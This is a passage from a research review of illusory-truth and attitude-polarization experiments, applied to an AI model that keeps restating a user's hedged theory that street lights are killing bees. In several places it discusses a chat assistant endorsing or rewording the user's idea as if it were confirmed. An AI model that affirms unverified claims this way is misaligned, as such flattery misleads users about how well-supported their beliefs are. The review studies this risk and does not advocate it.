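The dispute matters less for someone with a conjecture, because if nobody knows the answer, k is zero and the two models become identical. In the example, both predict that repetition raises "true" answers from 50 to 60 percent. The person with the theory about street lights does not know what is harming the bees, so they have no stored answer to consult first or second. The order would matter more for an entomologist who had already read studies that ruled out the lights.

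### Far-fetched claims, opinions and guesses

Some ideas that people bring to a language model are much less plausible than trivia. Lacassagne and colleagues showed 232 people eight highly implausible statements, such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs", five times each. The participants then rated these and eight new ones on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). New statements averaged −43.57 and repeated ones −41.21. Repetition raised the ratings slightly, but people still thought the claims were almost certainly false.

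Earlier experiments found no effect for claims like these, possibly because they used coarser ratings and fewer repetitions. Suppose repetition makes every statement seem 0.2 standard deviations more plausible, and people answer "true" whenever a statement's plausibility at that moment passes a threshold. If they call a new statement true half the time, they will call it true 58 percent of the time once it is repeated. For a statement two standard deviations below the threshold, the proportion rises only from 2.3 to 3.6 percent, which would be easy to miss.

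About 53 percent of Lacassagne and colleagues' participants rated repeated statements as truer, on average, than new ones, while 28 percent rated them as less true and the rest showed no difference. The researchers suggest that some people may treat ease of processing as a sign of falsehood when every statement is absurd. However, each participant rated only eight repeated and eight new statements, so chance alone would produce some differences in both directions. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, where most participants rated 128 statements, 85 percent rated the repeated ones as truer on average.

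A user's idea might also be an opinion. In *That's just like, your opinion, man*, Riesthuis and Woods (2023) rewrote trivia as opinions, such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s", and ran three experiments with 552 people. In the first two, participants first judged whether each statement was worded as a fact or an opinion, then played Tetris for five minutes, and then rated these statements and new ones for truth on a seven-point scale.

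In the first experiment, repetition raised ratings by 0.16 points for true factual statements and by 0.49 for false ones, but not for opinions. The second experiment added political opinions, such as "The death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime", and again found no effect for either kind of opinion. In the third, participants sorted the statements by topic instead of labelling them as facts or opinions. Repetition then raised ratings of both kinds of opinion by 0.12 points, the same as for facts. Thinking of a statement as an opinion may therefore prevent the effect.

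Riesthuis and Woods also report a reversal in the first two experiments. Repeated non-political opinions scored lower than new ones when they counted only the repeated opinions that participants had labelled as opinions. This result is less convincing because the comparison leaves out repeated opinions that participants had mistaken for facts, which may have been the most believable, but does not filter the new opinions in the same way.

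The theory about the bees is a factual claim that the user cannot yet confirm, not an opinion in this sense, so it is more like the false trivia, where the effect was largest. The main difference is that the user began with "perhaps", and there is little evidence on claims that people first read in a hedged form. Ye and colleagues found a corrected effect of 0.01 when a phrase such as "it is unlikely that" came before the statement. Phrases such as "it is certain that" also seemed to reduce the effect, to 0.16, so any comment on a statement's truth may make readers more careful. These estimates rest on only ten and seven measurements, and Hassan and Barber cite an experiment by Stanley and colleagues in which the effect persisted despite wording that cast doubt on the statement.

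Questions may be another exception. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* cites work by Calvillo and Harris in which repeating headlines phrased as questions did not raise their perceived truth. A user who keeps asking whether the lights are to blame might be less affected than one who reads that they are. Any protection could disappear if the model's continuations turned the question into a statement.

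### What a shift of 0.2 points means

Many of these effects are around 0.2 points on a six- or seven-point scale. Because people rate in whole numbers, an average that rises from 4.0 to 4.2 may mean that one rating in five rose by one point and the rest stayed the same, or that some ratings rose by more and others fell. The average doesn't show how much one person's belief in one idea changed.

A rise of 0.2 points on a six-point scale equals 4 percentage points if 1 stands for 0 percent, 6 stands for 100 percent and the steps are equal. A user who gave the street-light theory a 50 percent chance of being right would now give it 54 percent. This is only an approximation, because participants did not rate probabilities and may not have treated the steps as equal.

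By the same conversion, the rise of 1.23 points after 27 exposures is about 25 percentage points. That is substantial, but smaller than the rise in the earlier example, where a user counted five restatements as independent evidence and went from 50 to 88 percent. The trivia experiments do not support such a large rise from five repetitions alone.

Riesthuis and Woods argue that even 0.2 points on a seven-point scale can matter. Repeating a claim takes almost no effort, so small effects might accumulate, and a small push may be enough to move an ambiguous claim to the "true" side of the scale. Hassan and Barber found that each additional repetition adds less, which weakens the first argument. The second is more persuasive, but it applies mainly to undecided people. Someone wondering whether to ask the council to switch off the lights might do so if they were 54 percent sure but not if they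 were 50 percent sure, whereas someone who was already 80 percent sure would probably ask anyway.

A small shift also matters more across a large group. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If half the group leaned towards believing a claim, and ratings followed a bell curve with that spread, a shift of 0.2 points would move about 6 more people in every hundred to the "true" side.

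Participants usually rate statements in which they have no stake, and a higher rating does not show that they are convinced or that they would defend the claim or act on it. *The Trajectory of Truth* limits its conclusions to statements that do not concern "dearly held beliefs", and a user's own theory may well be one.

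## Does rewording or a different speaker make repetition more convincing?

Rewording a claim or changing the speaker probably doesn't make repetition more convincing, at least for short factual claims from strangers. *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* (Pillai and Fazio, 2024) reports three experiments with 718 adults in the United States. Repetition raised belief by about the same amount whether or not the wording changed, and whether one person or three had shared the claim. Both kinds of change occur when an AI model keeps restating a user's ideas.

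Rewording should weaken the illusory truth effect if the effect depends on perceptual fluency, but not if it depends on conceptual fluency. Neither account gives a role to the number of speakers. But people may take repetition as a sign that many others agree. In that case, new wordings and additional speakers should both strengthen the effect, since several people who put the same thing in their own words look like a consensus. Pillai and Fazio expected exact repetition to increase belief more than rewording, because it makes both the words and the meaning easier to process.

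### Headlines in several wordings

The first experiment used 36 true news stories. For each story, Pillai and Fazio collected four headlines from different outlets. The headlines for a story about an attempt to poison the water supply of Oldsmar, Florida, included "A Hacker Tried to Poison a Florida City's Water Supply, Officials Say" and "Feds tracking down hacker who tried to poison Florida town's water supply". Pillai and Fazio randomly picked one of each story's four headlines for participants to judge later.

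In the exposure phase, 262 participants rated how interesting they found 72 headlines. For 12 stories, they saw the test headline three times. For another 12, the paraphrased condition, they saw three other wordings of the headline once each, but never the test headline itself. Immediately afterwards, they rated how true each of the 36 test headlines was from 1 to 6, including 12 about stories they had not seen before.

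New headlines averaged 3.64, verbatim repeats 3.84 and paraphrased repeats 3.81. The gain was 0.20 points for verbatim repeats and 0.17 for paraphrased ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Real headlines are imperfect paraphrases of each other. "Feds tracking down hacker" adds that investigators are looking for the hacker, and another version names the town and cites a sheriff. The reworded headlines therefore added some details as well as restating the story, and readers may have guessed that they came from several outlets. Either the added details or the impression of several sources could have made the story more convincing and hidden a loss from the unfamiliar wording. Pillai and Fazio recognise part of this problem, noting that a boost from apparent consensus might have cancelled out a boost from perceptual fluency.

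When an experiment finds no difference, there may be none, or the experiment may have been too weak to detect it. To help decide between these, Pillai and Fazio calculated a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio of the kind described earlier:

Bayes factor = P(results, if wording makes no difference) / P(results, if wording makes some difference)

The Bayes factor was 8.4 in favor of no difference, which statisticians usually describe as moderate evidence. Someone who started with even odds should now be about 89 percent sure that wording made no difference. But that figure depends on how large a difference the calculation assumes wording would make if it mattered. Pillai and Fazio used a standard setting that gives a 50 percent chance to differences larger than 0.7 standard deviations. A very small difference would fit the results about as well as no difference would, so the Bayes factor is mainly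 evidence against large differences.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.03 points in favour of rewording to 0.09 in favour of exact repetition. If the true difference were 0.09, rewording would remove almost half of the effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repetition still makes a claim more convincing when the words change, but weaker evidence that it does so as much as exact repetition.

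### One person or three

In the second experiment, 229 participants saw each headline in the same words every time, next to a photograph of someone who had supposedly shared it online. The same person appeared all three times for 12 headlines, and a different person appeared each time for another 12. Pillai and Fazio told participants to pay attention to who shared what, and removed the photographs before the truth ratings. Those ratings averaged 3.81 for headlines from one person, 3.79 for headlines from three people, and 3.66 for new headlines.

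Three people who share an identical headline may just be passing on the same article, which is only weak evidence of a consensus. In the third experiment, with 227 participants, three people therefore shared the story in three different wordings, while a single person repeated one wording. This comparison should have favored the three people most, but again they were no more convincing than the single person.

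| Experiment | New headlines | One wording or one person | Several wordings or people | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wording | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 | 8.4 |
| 2: people | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 | 9.3 |
| 3: both | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 | 12.2 |

Participants remembered the speakers poorly. After the truth ratings, they saw 12 of the headlines again and said how many different people had shared each, from none to three. In the second experiment, the average answer was 1.92 for headlines from one person and 2.11 for headlines from three. That gap is 0.19, and perfect memory would have produced a gap of 2. In the third experiment, the gap was 0.27. For headlines that nobody had shared, the average answer was about 0.7.

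People can't give much weight to a number they don't remember. Pillai and Fazio therefore looked separately at roughly the third of participants whose answers differed most between the two kinds of headline. Their answers differed by about one person, yet they rated both kinds as about equally true (3.88 and 3.90 in the second experiment, 3.83 and 3.81 in the third). But each participant's memory score came from only four headlines of each kind, so some of this group probably qualified through lucky guesses. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who know exactly how many others have made a claim.

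In the third experiment, participants also estimated what percentage of social media users would believe each headline. They estimated 56.2 percent for new headlines, 60.0 percent for headlines that one person had repeated, and 59.9 percent for headlines that three people had shared. Repetition made a headline seem more widely believed, but having three people share it instead of one did not increase the effect.

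This may be because participants did not see sharing a headline as agreeing with it. When Pillai and Fazio asked why the people in the photographs had shared the headlines, only 11.5 percent of participants mentioned belief or accuracy. A chat assistant that replies "You are probably right that the lighting is to blame" endorses the claim, so the result may not apply to chat assistants that respond this way.

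The people in the photographs were also strangers, and Pillai and Fazio suggest that readers might keep better track of friends, colleagues or a news outlet they trust. Someone who consults the same assistant every day may treat it more like a colleague than a stranger. The assistant could also gain credibility by repeating itself, if the title of *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) fairly summarizes the paper's four experiments.

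### Stricter paraphrases

Other researchers have avoided the extra details in real headlines by rewriting trivia statements according to strict rules. Pillai and Fazio give the example of "The pigeon has a lifetime superior to that of a rabbit", which becomes "A rabbit has a lifetime inferior to that of a pigeon". *The informative value of type of repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Reber, 2017), the paraphrase study mentioned earlier, took this approach and found the effect for verbatim repetition too.

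The second experiment in the same paper included repetitions that contradicted the original statement. When participants judged these immediately, they rated them less true than new statements, but after a week this difference had disappeared. If a model reverses a user's idea while rewording it, the user will probably notice during the session but may have forgotten a week later that the two versions conflicted.

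*Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) used paraphrases to separate how easy a statement is to understand from how easy it is to read. Participants read trivia such as "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag." Later they judged new statements and paraphrases of the old ones, such as "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys." The paraphrases appeared in a different font, and half of all statements were hard to read because the letters were close in colour to the background.

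In the first experiment, 132 people rated how true statements were on a six-point scale. Paraphrases of statements they had read scored 4.52, and new statements scored 4.09. Clear print raised ratings by 0.10 points. In the second experiment, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and found out only afterwards whether to judge its truth or its appearance. When they judged truth, repeated content added 0.82 points and clear print added 0.24. When they judged appearance, repeated content added 0.16 points and clear print added 1.28.

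This supports the view that truth judgements depend more on how easily people grasp a claim than on how easily they read it. If so, a model that rewords an idea still makes it easier to grasp, which is the more important part of the effect. But Vogel and colleagues did not include verbatim repetition in either experiment, so their results cannot show that paraphrases are as convincing as exact copies.

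The paraphrased trivia in these experiments also had a much larger effect than the reworded headlines, which added 0.17 points, even though participants had read the trivia only once and the headlines three times. The kind of claim may matter more than the wording. Pillai and Fazio cite another of their papers, whose title states that repetition increases belief more for trivia than for news headlines.

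Experiments on rewording are still rare. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* includes only 16 measurements from them.

Some of the effect of paraphrases may come from familiarity with the topic rather than repetition of the claim. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2011) describe a 1985 experiment in which Begg, Armour and Kerr found that people were more likely to endorse facts about a familiar topic than about an unfamiliar one. Someone who has read three headlines about the Florida hacker is familiar with both the topic and the claim, whereas the new headlines used for comparison were about other stories. Researchers could separate the two effects by including new claims about the hacker.

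### Testimonials from one customer or several

Marketing researchers had studied the effect of the number of speakers two decades earlier, because an advertiser can show the same satisfied customer repeatedly or a different one each time. For *Perceived Source Variability Versus Familiarity* (2002), Roggeveen and Johar invented testimonials for Australian products, including a shampoo that "leaves hair shiny with no residue", and put a made-up customer's name on each.

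In the first experiment, 80 students read some testimonials twice, about 20 minutes apart. Repetition raised truth ratings from 3.94 to 4.23 on a seven-point scale. Adding a second customer's name to a testimonial made no reliable difference, but both names appeared each time. Roggeveen and Johar therefore ran another experiment, with 80 students, in which one customer made the claim first and a different one repeated it. These claims averaged 4.29, compared with 4.30 for claims that the same customer made twice.

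Students were bad at counting the customers, too. On average, they thought 1.36 people had made a repeated claim when the true number was one, and 1.42 when it was two. But they gave higher ratings to claims they believed had come from two people, at 4.24 against 4.06. Believing that several people support a claim might make it more convincing, or students may have found some claims more convincing for other reasons and assumed that more people had made them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

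The third experiment gave a different result for implausible claims. In three sessions, sixty students read testimonials from consumer groups, and the instructions stated each time whether the group was the same as before. On a nine-point scale, implausible claims averaged 4.19 when they were new, 4.68 when one group had made them three times, and 5.24 when three groups had made them. Only the last average was reliably higher than the first. For plausible claims, repetition had no reliable effect, whether one group or three made them.

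Roggeveen and Johar conclude that several sources can make a claim more convincing when it is hard to believe, but the evidence for this is thin. They do not report a direct comparison between one group and three, and their other tests imply that the 0.56-point gap is about as large as its standard error. Pillai and Fazio add that the experiment compared separate sets of participants, a design that tends to shrink the effect of repetition. Still, it remains possible that an odd theory benefits more than a plausible one from a document in which a narrator, a scientist and a beekeeper all seem to support it.

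### When one voice seems like many

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, studied how popular a repeated opinion seems, rather than how true. In one of their six experiments, students at the University of Michigan read comments from a supposed focus group of five New Jersey homeowners. The comments supported preserving open space and made much the same point in different words. Students who read one comment estimated that 57 percent of homeowners in the state agreed. The estimate was 66 percent among students who read three comments from one man, and 72 percent among those who read the same three comments from three different men.

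Most students knew how many people had spoken, and the pattern held when Weaver and colleagues included only those students in the analysis, so they were not simply mistaking Jim for three people. They gave some weight to the number of speakers but also treated Jim's second and third comments as a sign of wider support.

Weaver and colleagues report that one repetitive speaker had 90 percent of the influence of three separate speakers. This figure appears to compare the final estimates, which would have been well above zero after a single comment. In the open-space experiment, Jim's two extra comments raised the estimate by 9 percentage points, while comments from two other men raised it by 15. Measured by these increases, the repetitive speaker had about 60 percent of the influence of the separate speakers.

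In another experiment, Weaver and colleagues gave participants no reason to think that the writer meant something by the repetition. The 305 participants read an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party who wanted the party to take a more moderate position on reproductive rights. For some participants, the email program seemed to have printed the same message three times. This group estimated that 44 percent of the party agreed with the writer, compared with 38 percent among those who saw the message once. The difference remained when the analysis included only people who knew they had read identical copies from one writer.

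Recognising that a statement is repeated may be equally unhelpful when people judge whether it is true. In the experiments on instructed repetition described earlier, Mattavelli and colleagues labelled some statements to show whether they were repeated. When participants had actually read the statements before, the label made no difference to their truth ratings.

Knowing a group's views helped people discount one person's repetition, but only briefly. In another experiment by Weaver and colleagues, one person's repeated comments raised students' estimates of support within the Belgian party from 43 to 63 percent. The same comments had no such effect when they came from a member of the Republican Party, whose position the students already knew. Princeton students, who knew that professional schools were unpopular on campus, likewise ignored one student's repeated calls for them when they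 estimated support immediately. When they first read an unrelated article for about five minutes, three comments from one student led to higher estimates than one comment did (4.37 against 3.55 on a seven-point scale).

An opinion can seem more popular without becoming more persuasive. Weaver and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty in which students read arguments for compulsory final exams. Three arguments from one student persuaded them no more than one did. Harkins and Petty did not ask how many other students supported the exams, so their finding does not contradict the later results. Someone who has worked on the street-light theory in a curated loop might overestimate how many people suspect the lights, even if their own confidence in the theory has not grown.

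### Do people notice when sources are not independent?

Agreement among several people is good evidence only if they reached their views separately. For example, ten newspapers that all rely on one interview add little evidence beyond the interview itself.

Studies of whether people distinguish independent sources from a single repeated source have produced mixed results. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) reported an "illusion of consensus", in which people failed to distinguish a true consensus from a false one. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) found that people were more sensitive to the difference. According to Pillai and Fazio's summary, people were more confident in a claim when several independent sources supported it than when a single source repeated it.

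The layout may partly explain why that result differs from Pillai and Fazio's. Participants in the 2022 study read a series of articles on one topic, which they could easily compare. Pillai and Fazio scattered the repeated headlines among dozens of others, so participants had to reconstruct the consensus from memory. A curated loop resembles both studies. Its passages are about one topic and sit in one document, but the document may be long, and nothing in the text marks the beekeeper's suspicion as a reworking of the user's opening line.

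Mitchell and Zaragoza found in 1996 that false suggestions about an event created more false memories when people encountered them in varied contexts than when the context stayed the same. This finding concerns false memories rather than truth ratings, but people might also find it harder to trace an idea to its origin (source monitoring) when it comes back as a story, a forum comment and a notebook entry.

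It is less clear that forgetting the source makes people believe a claim more. In a master's thesis, Koger tested whether people with weaker memory for sources show a larger illusory truth effect, and did not find the predicted link. *Reading is believing*, discussed earlier, found that repetition improved students' memory for sources.

None of these experiments made the participant one of the speakers. Jim himself might see his comments differently, because he would know that he had made the point. Brauer and colleagues came closer to testing this in 1995, when they studied people who heard others in a group discussion take up their own arguments.

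### Questions that come back as statements

A model may reword a user's question as a statement. For example, a user asks, "Could the street lights be the reason the town is losing its bees?", and the model then states that they are. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, tested how repetition affects claims that people first read as questions. They used 40 obscure claims, half of them true, such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia".

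The first experiment had 100 participants. One group read and judged the claims as statements, and another read and judged them as questions, such as "Are the largest lithium deposits in the world located in Bolivia?" Repetition had a large effect on the statements, with a Cohen's d of 0.87. For questions, d was only 0.24, which was not statistically significant.

The second experiment, with 325 participants, added a group that first read the claims as questions but later judged them as statements. Repetition still had a large effect on people who read only statements (d = 1.04). The effect was small but statistically significant across the two groups that began with questions (d = 0.31). Changing the questions to statements made no reliable difference, though the evidence for no difference was weak, with a Bayes factor of about 2.3 to 1.

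These results are less reassuring than those of Calvillo and Harris, who found no effect for questions. Their participants knew whether the headlines were true, so a question may have prompted them to use that knowledge. They also judged the repeated questions against new statements, so it is hard to separate the effect of repetition from that of the question form. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini used claims that few people could check from memory, and phrasing these as questions gave only partial protection.

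Questions did not seem to reduce the effect of repetition by making claims harder to process. In the first experiment, participants judged repeated claims about 0.7 seconds faster than new ones, whether they had read statements or questions. Those who read questions may have found the repeated claims easier to process but given that ease less weight. A question can also lead the reader to consider other answers, so someone who reads a question about lithium in Bolivia starts to wonder about Australia.

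The third experiment gave 235 people a mixture of statements and questions. Repetition again had a smaller effect on questions (d = 0.16) than on statements (d = 0.31). It also increased people's certainty about their answers less for questions than for statements. The effect for statements was much smaller than in the second experiment, perhaps because the questions made participants more doubtful about everything they read. But participants also had longer to read each claim and had to rate their certainty, and either change could have contributed.

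The group that moved from questions to statements is the most similar to the user with the theory about bees. But participants saw a claim as a statement only when they had to judge it, whereas a user may read five or six assertions from the model before stopping to think. Each assertion is an ordinary exposure to a statement, and the protection the original question gave may not last through them.

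Any benefit of phrasing a claim as a question may also weaken with time. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini cite 2006 research by Pandelaere and Dewitte, which found that people sometimes misremember questions as statements. A user could then recall having read that street lights harm bees, when the text only asked whether they did. The researchers also chose every claim, as in the experiments on wording and speakers. Participants had no particular reason to wonder about lithium in Bolivia, while someone who types a question about street lights usually suspects the answer already.

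## What changes when the repeated idea is your own?

People who state an opinion several times tend to become more extreme in it, even if nobody replies. The effect may be stronger when other people take up and repeat their arguments. This evidence comes from experiments on the political opinions of American students in the early 1990s. None involved AI, and the researchers measured how extreme an opinion was, not how true a claim seemed.

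Memory also matters more when the idea is your own. Someone who forgets that they came up with the street-light theory may later mistake it for someone else's finding.

### Stating a view when nobody answers

Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, measured extremity as the distance between a person's rating and the neutral midpoint of a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support". The midpoint is 15, so ratings of 5 and 25 both have an extremity of 10, and the maximum is 14.

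In one experiment, a computer showed 61 students political issues such as capital punishment and acid rain for nine seconds each. The students said aloud how they felt about each issue, and were told they could be neutral. Some issues came up once and others three or five times. The students then rated these issues, along with some that had not come up. The extremity of their ratings averaged 7.98 for issues they had not spoken about, 7.78 after one statement, 8.20 after three and 9.08 after five. With trivia, about half of the rise came from the first exposure, but here a single statement made no apparent difference.

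An earlier experiment with 150 students used written answers. Opinions became more extreme among students who repeatedly chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad", but not among those who repeatedly marked a nine-point scale. Downing and colleagues suspect that the second group remembered roughly where they had put their earlier marks and marked the same area again. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

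As students returned to an issue, their spoken answers became slightly more extreme and included fewer reasons, although both trends narrowly missed statistical significance. Downing and colleagues propose that opinions may harden because people practise a short, blunt version of their view and later give a rating to match it.

They found something similar with colours, where nobody has an opinion to defend. Fifty-five students saw Chinese characters in shades from red through purple to blue, and named the colour each time. When the characters reappeared in black, students remembered the ones they had seen most often as closer to pure red or pure blue. Better memory for those characters could explain part of this, since students who had forgotten a colour may have chosen the middle of the scale.

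A user who types the street-light theory five times might therefore move from "perhaps the lights are one reason" to "it's the lights" even if no model restates it. To measure what the model's restatements add, a researcher would need a comparison group that types the idea just as often and gets no reply.

### Recalling a claim instead of rereading it

People also go over their ideas silently. Ozubko and Fugelsang tested whether recalling a claim makes it more convincing. They used 24 supposed facts, each paired with a conclusion that it supported or undermined. For example, "A crocodile can run up to a speed of 16 kilometers per hour" undermines the conclusion that crocodiles can run at highway speeds.

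The 257 participants rated how accurate the conclusions were. One group saw each fact for the first time next to its conclusion. Two other groups had already read the facts, one group once and the other three times, and saw them again. A fourth group had read the facts once and had to rely on memory. Ozubko and Fugelsang measured how much the facts changed people's ratings by comparing them with ratings from people who had seen no facts.

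Facts recalled from memory affected the ratings more than facts seen for the first time (d = 0.74) or the second time (d = 0.48), and about as much as facts seen for the fourth time. Ozubko and Fugelsang suggest that people process information from memory more easily than information they read.

People may also have remembered the facts in a simplified form. One fact was that 4 percent of athletes' injuries involve the wrist and hand. Someone who remembers this as "hardly any" would more firmly reject the conclusion that such injuries are common than someone looking at the figure. Participants recognised 93 percent of the facts afterwards, but recognising a sentence is easier than recalling its details. The instructions also told everyone to treat the facts as true, so the experiment shows how strongly people relied on them, and only indirectly how far they believed them.

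If the result holds for people's own ideas, thinking about the street lights on the way home could strengthen the idea as much as rereading the session. Counting only the restatements on the screen would then miss many of the occasions that strengthen it.

### When listeners reuse a speaker's arguments

When people who already agree discuss an issue, they tend to become more extreme, which psychologists call group polarization. The usual explanations are that they hear new arguments for their side, or discover that others share their view more than they had thought. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, suspected that speaking also contributes. This is hard to test in ordinary conversation, because people who talk a lot about an issue usually hear a lot about it too.

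In their first study, Brauer and colleagues put 140 students into 35 groups of four. For each group, a computer picked five political issues on which all four members leaned the same way or were neutral. It also picked a sixth on which they disagreed, to make the exercise feel less artificial. The students then met in pairs for 15 one-minute rounds. In each round, each student spoke for 30 seconds on an assigned issue while the other listened without replying. The schedule varied how often a student spoke about each issue, from never to six times, and how often the student heard about it. The two counts were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.06).

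For each group, the researchers fitted an equation of this form to the ratings on the five shared issues:

extremity afterwards = a + SAY × (times stated) + HEAR × (times heard) + c × (extremity beforehand)

On average, each additional time students stated their own view was associated with a 0.09-point increase in extremity on a scale from 0 to 14, or about half a point for six statements. Each additional statement they heard was associated with an average increase of 0.05 points, which could easily be due to chance. In a separate equation, each additional person a student heard from was associated with an increase of 0.21 points, just short of statistical significance.

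SAY varied a lot between groups. To find out why, Brauer and colleagues transcribed the discussions of 16 groups, eight with high SAY and eight with low SAY. Two coders who did not know the groups' SAY values divided the speeches into separate ideas and looked for argument integration, one speaker's use of an argument another speaker had made earlier.

SAY tended to be larger in groups where listeners later reused a speaker's arguments more often (r = 0.57). The correlation was 0.62 when the researchers also counted speakers who borrowed from their listeners, and it was still 0.54 after they allowed for the quality of the arguments. Speakers who repeated their own arguments showed a weaker link (r = 0.35), which was not statistically significant.

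The coders counted reuse under two rules. The strict rule required the same or very similar wording, while the lenient rule also allowed the same idea in different words. If one student said that gays and lesbians should have the same rights as anybody else, and another later said that people should have equal rights whatever their sexual orientation, this was reuse only under the lenient rule. Brauer and colleagues report that the lenient rule gave similar but stronger results.

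This fits the experiments on headlines and trivia, in which repetition still made claims seem truer when the wording changed. It does not show that a reworded argument has more effect than an exact copy, because the lenient count includes both. The strict count may have given weaker results because it missed much of the reuse.

The correlation of 0.57 is also very uncertain. With 16 groups, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.83. Leaving out the groups in the middle tends to make a correlation stronger than it would be across all 35 groups. Brauer and colleagues had not predicted the result, and they found it among 18 correlations. Lively groups might both borrow more arguments and become more extreme, without one causing the other.

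### A group member who repeats on purpose

Brauer and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which they decided who would reuse arguments. They formed groups of three students who broadly agreed on five issues, and each group talked for 16 minutes. The researchers told two members to keep bringing up two issues each. In half the groups, they privately told the third member to use the others' arguments as much as possible, by repeating or rephrasing them. In the other half, the third member had to avoid the others' arguments and give little feedback. The researchers analyzed 44 groups after excluding two whose members turned out to disagree strongly.

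SAY averaged 0.44 in groups with a member who reused arguments and 0.14 in the others. At those averages, a student who stated a view five times would become 2.2 points more extreme in the first kind of group and 0.7 points more extreme in the second. The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant at the 0.05 level (95 percent confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.65).

One group in the reuse condition had a SAY value of −1.06, far below the rest. Its members had almost nothing to say, and in the recording they said at least 30 times that they knew nothing about an issue. Without this group, the average in the reuse condition rises to 0.51 and the difference becomes significant. The researchers had a good reason to exclude it, but they decided to do so after seeing the results. They also tried a method that keeps every group but uses only the rank order of the values,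 which gave a p-value of 0.056.

Average extremity rose from 8.36 before the discussions to 8.85 afterwards, but the rise was not reliably larger in groups with a member who reused arguments. This makes the finding harder to interpret, because reuse seemed to strengthen the link between speaking often and becoming extreme without clearly making the groups more extreme overall. Students could also partly choose how often they spoke, so those who cared more about an issue may have both talked about it more and shifted their views further.

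The study may equally have underestimated the effect of reuse, because it compared more reuse with less rather than with none. In the ten discussions the researchers transcribed, groups told to reuse arguments did so 11 times on average, but groups told to avoid it still did so six times.

The instructions also combined restatement with endorsement. They suggested that the third member use phrases such as "I agree with Andy that we should …", while counterparts in the other groups had to avoid even "Good point!" If the speakers did become more extreme, the agreement may have mattered more than the repetition.

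Attitude extremity is also a different measure from perceived truth. Someone can judge how likely a factual claim is to be true, such as "The street lights are harming the bees", and can support or oppose a policy, such as "The council should switch off the street lights". They might come to support the policy more strongly while remaining just as unsure about the bees. The two measures may respond differently to repetition, since Riesthuis and Woods found little or no rise in truth ratings when they repeated opinions.

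### A language model in the listener's place

Brauer and colleagues offer three explanations for why reuse might make speakers more extreme, but did not test them against each other. Each explanation leads to a different expectation about a language model.

When people hear their own argument from someone else, it could become more vivid and easier to remember, and so carry more weight when they next think about the issue. A model's text could do this too, because the effect depends only on the argument coming back in a striking form. If a model restates a user's idea as a line in a beekeeper's notebook, for example, that line may stay in the user's mind longer than their own opening sentence, and knowing that a model generated it would not make it less memorable.

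Speakers might also feel responsible for an argument once they have persuaded other people, who may blame them if it turns out to be wrong. This should matter less with a model, because in a curated loop no person has changed their mind and nobody will bring up the mistake later. The user might start to feel responsible only after showing the text to the neighbours.

Brauer and colleagues find validation the most plausible explanation, meaning that when others use a speaker's argument, the speaker concludes that it must be a good one. This is sensible when listeners have a choice, because someone who hears five arguments and repeats one has chosen it over the other four. A model that restates the only idea in its prompt hasn't made that kind of choice.

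Users may still feel validated. In the second study, the researchers had asked the third member to reuse arguments, and the other two did not know this. If validation explains the result, people can feel encouraged by repetition that someone else arranged. But the third member chose which arguments to use and was told to voice agreement only when it was genuine, so the reuse was some evidence of their quality. Experiments with agreeable chatbots are closer to the situation of a user whose ideas get approval regardless of merit.

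The label suggested earlier, "generated from your own sentence", would also help separate validation from vividness, because it should reduce validation but leave vividness intact.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

A user can feel validated by a restatement only if they remember having the idea first. Once they forget, they can make a different error and mistake the model's restatement for a second opinion.

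Psychologists have mostly studied the reverse error, unconscious plagiarism, in which people remember someone else's idea as their own. In the standard experiment, from Brown and Murphy (1989), members of a group take turns suggesting ideas, and each later tries to recall only their own.

In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) asked groups of four students for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a brick. Each student then listed three improvements to some of the group's ideas, imagined and rated others, and did not see the rest again. A week later, 27 students tried to recall their own ideas. Each set included 12 ideas from other people. On average, students wrongly claimed 0.26 ideas from the set they had not seen again, 0.50 from the set they had imagined, and about 1.36 from the set they had improved.

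Perfect and Stark think people later confuse improving an idea with having it because the two are so similar. Richer detail alone does not seem to cause this confusion. In an earlier experiment of theirs, people imagined ideas that somebody else had already improved, and they were no more likely to claim these as their own than ideas they had not worked on. Perfect and Stark also report that improving an idea leads to far more plagiarism than hearing it again.

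A user who edits a model's continuation of their writing may later remember the model's contribution as their own. For example, if the model makes up a detail about bees resting badly near lamps and the user polishes the sentence, a month later it could feel like something the user had noticed in the garden.

People also credit their own ideas to others. In one experiment in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016), pairs of students took turns naming examples of categories such as fruit and sports. Later, 19 of them wrote down what they could recall in two columns, one for their own answers and one for their partner's. After a day, they credited their partner with 6 percent of their own answers and themselves with 9 percent of their partner's. After a week, the figures were 17 and 22 percent. The differences between the two kinds of error were not statistically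 significant, so the students showed no clear tendency to favour themselves.

People are less likely to forget that they thought of a theory than that they said the word "apple". But the ideas in a long session vary in importance, and a passing remark may be no more memorable than a single word. Hollins and colleagues also describe the "it-had-to-be-you" effect, a common finding that when people wrongly believe they have encountered something before, they usually credit it to someone else. If the effect extends to faintly remembered ideas, users may tend to credit their own to the model.

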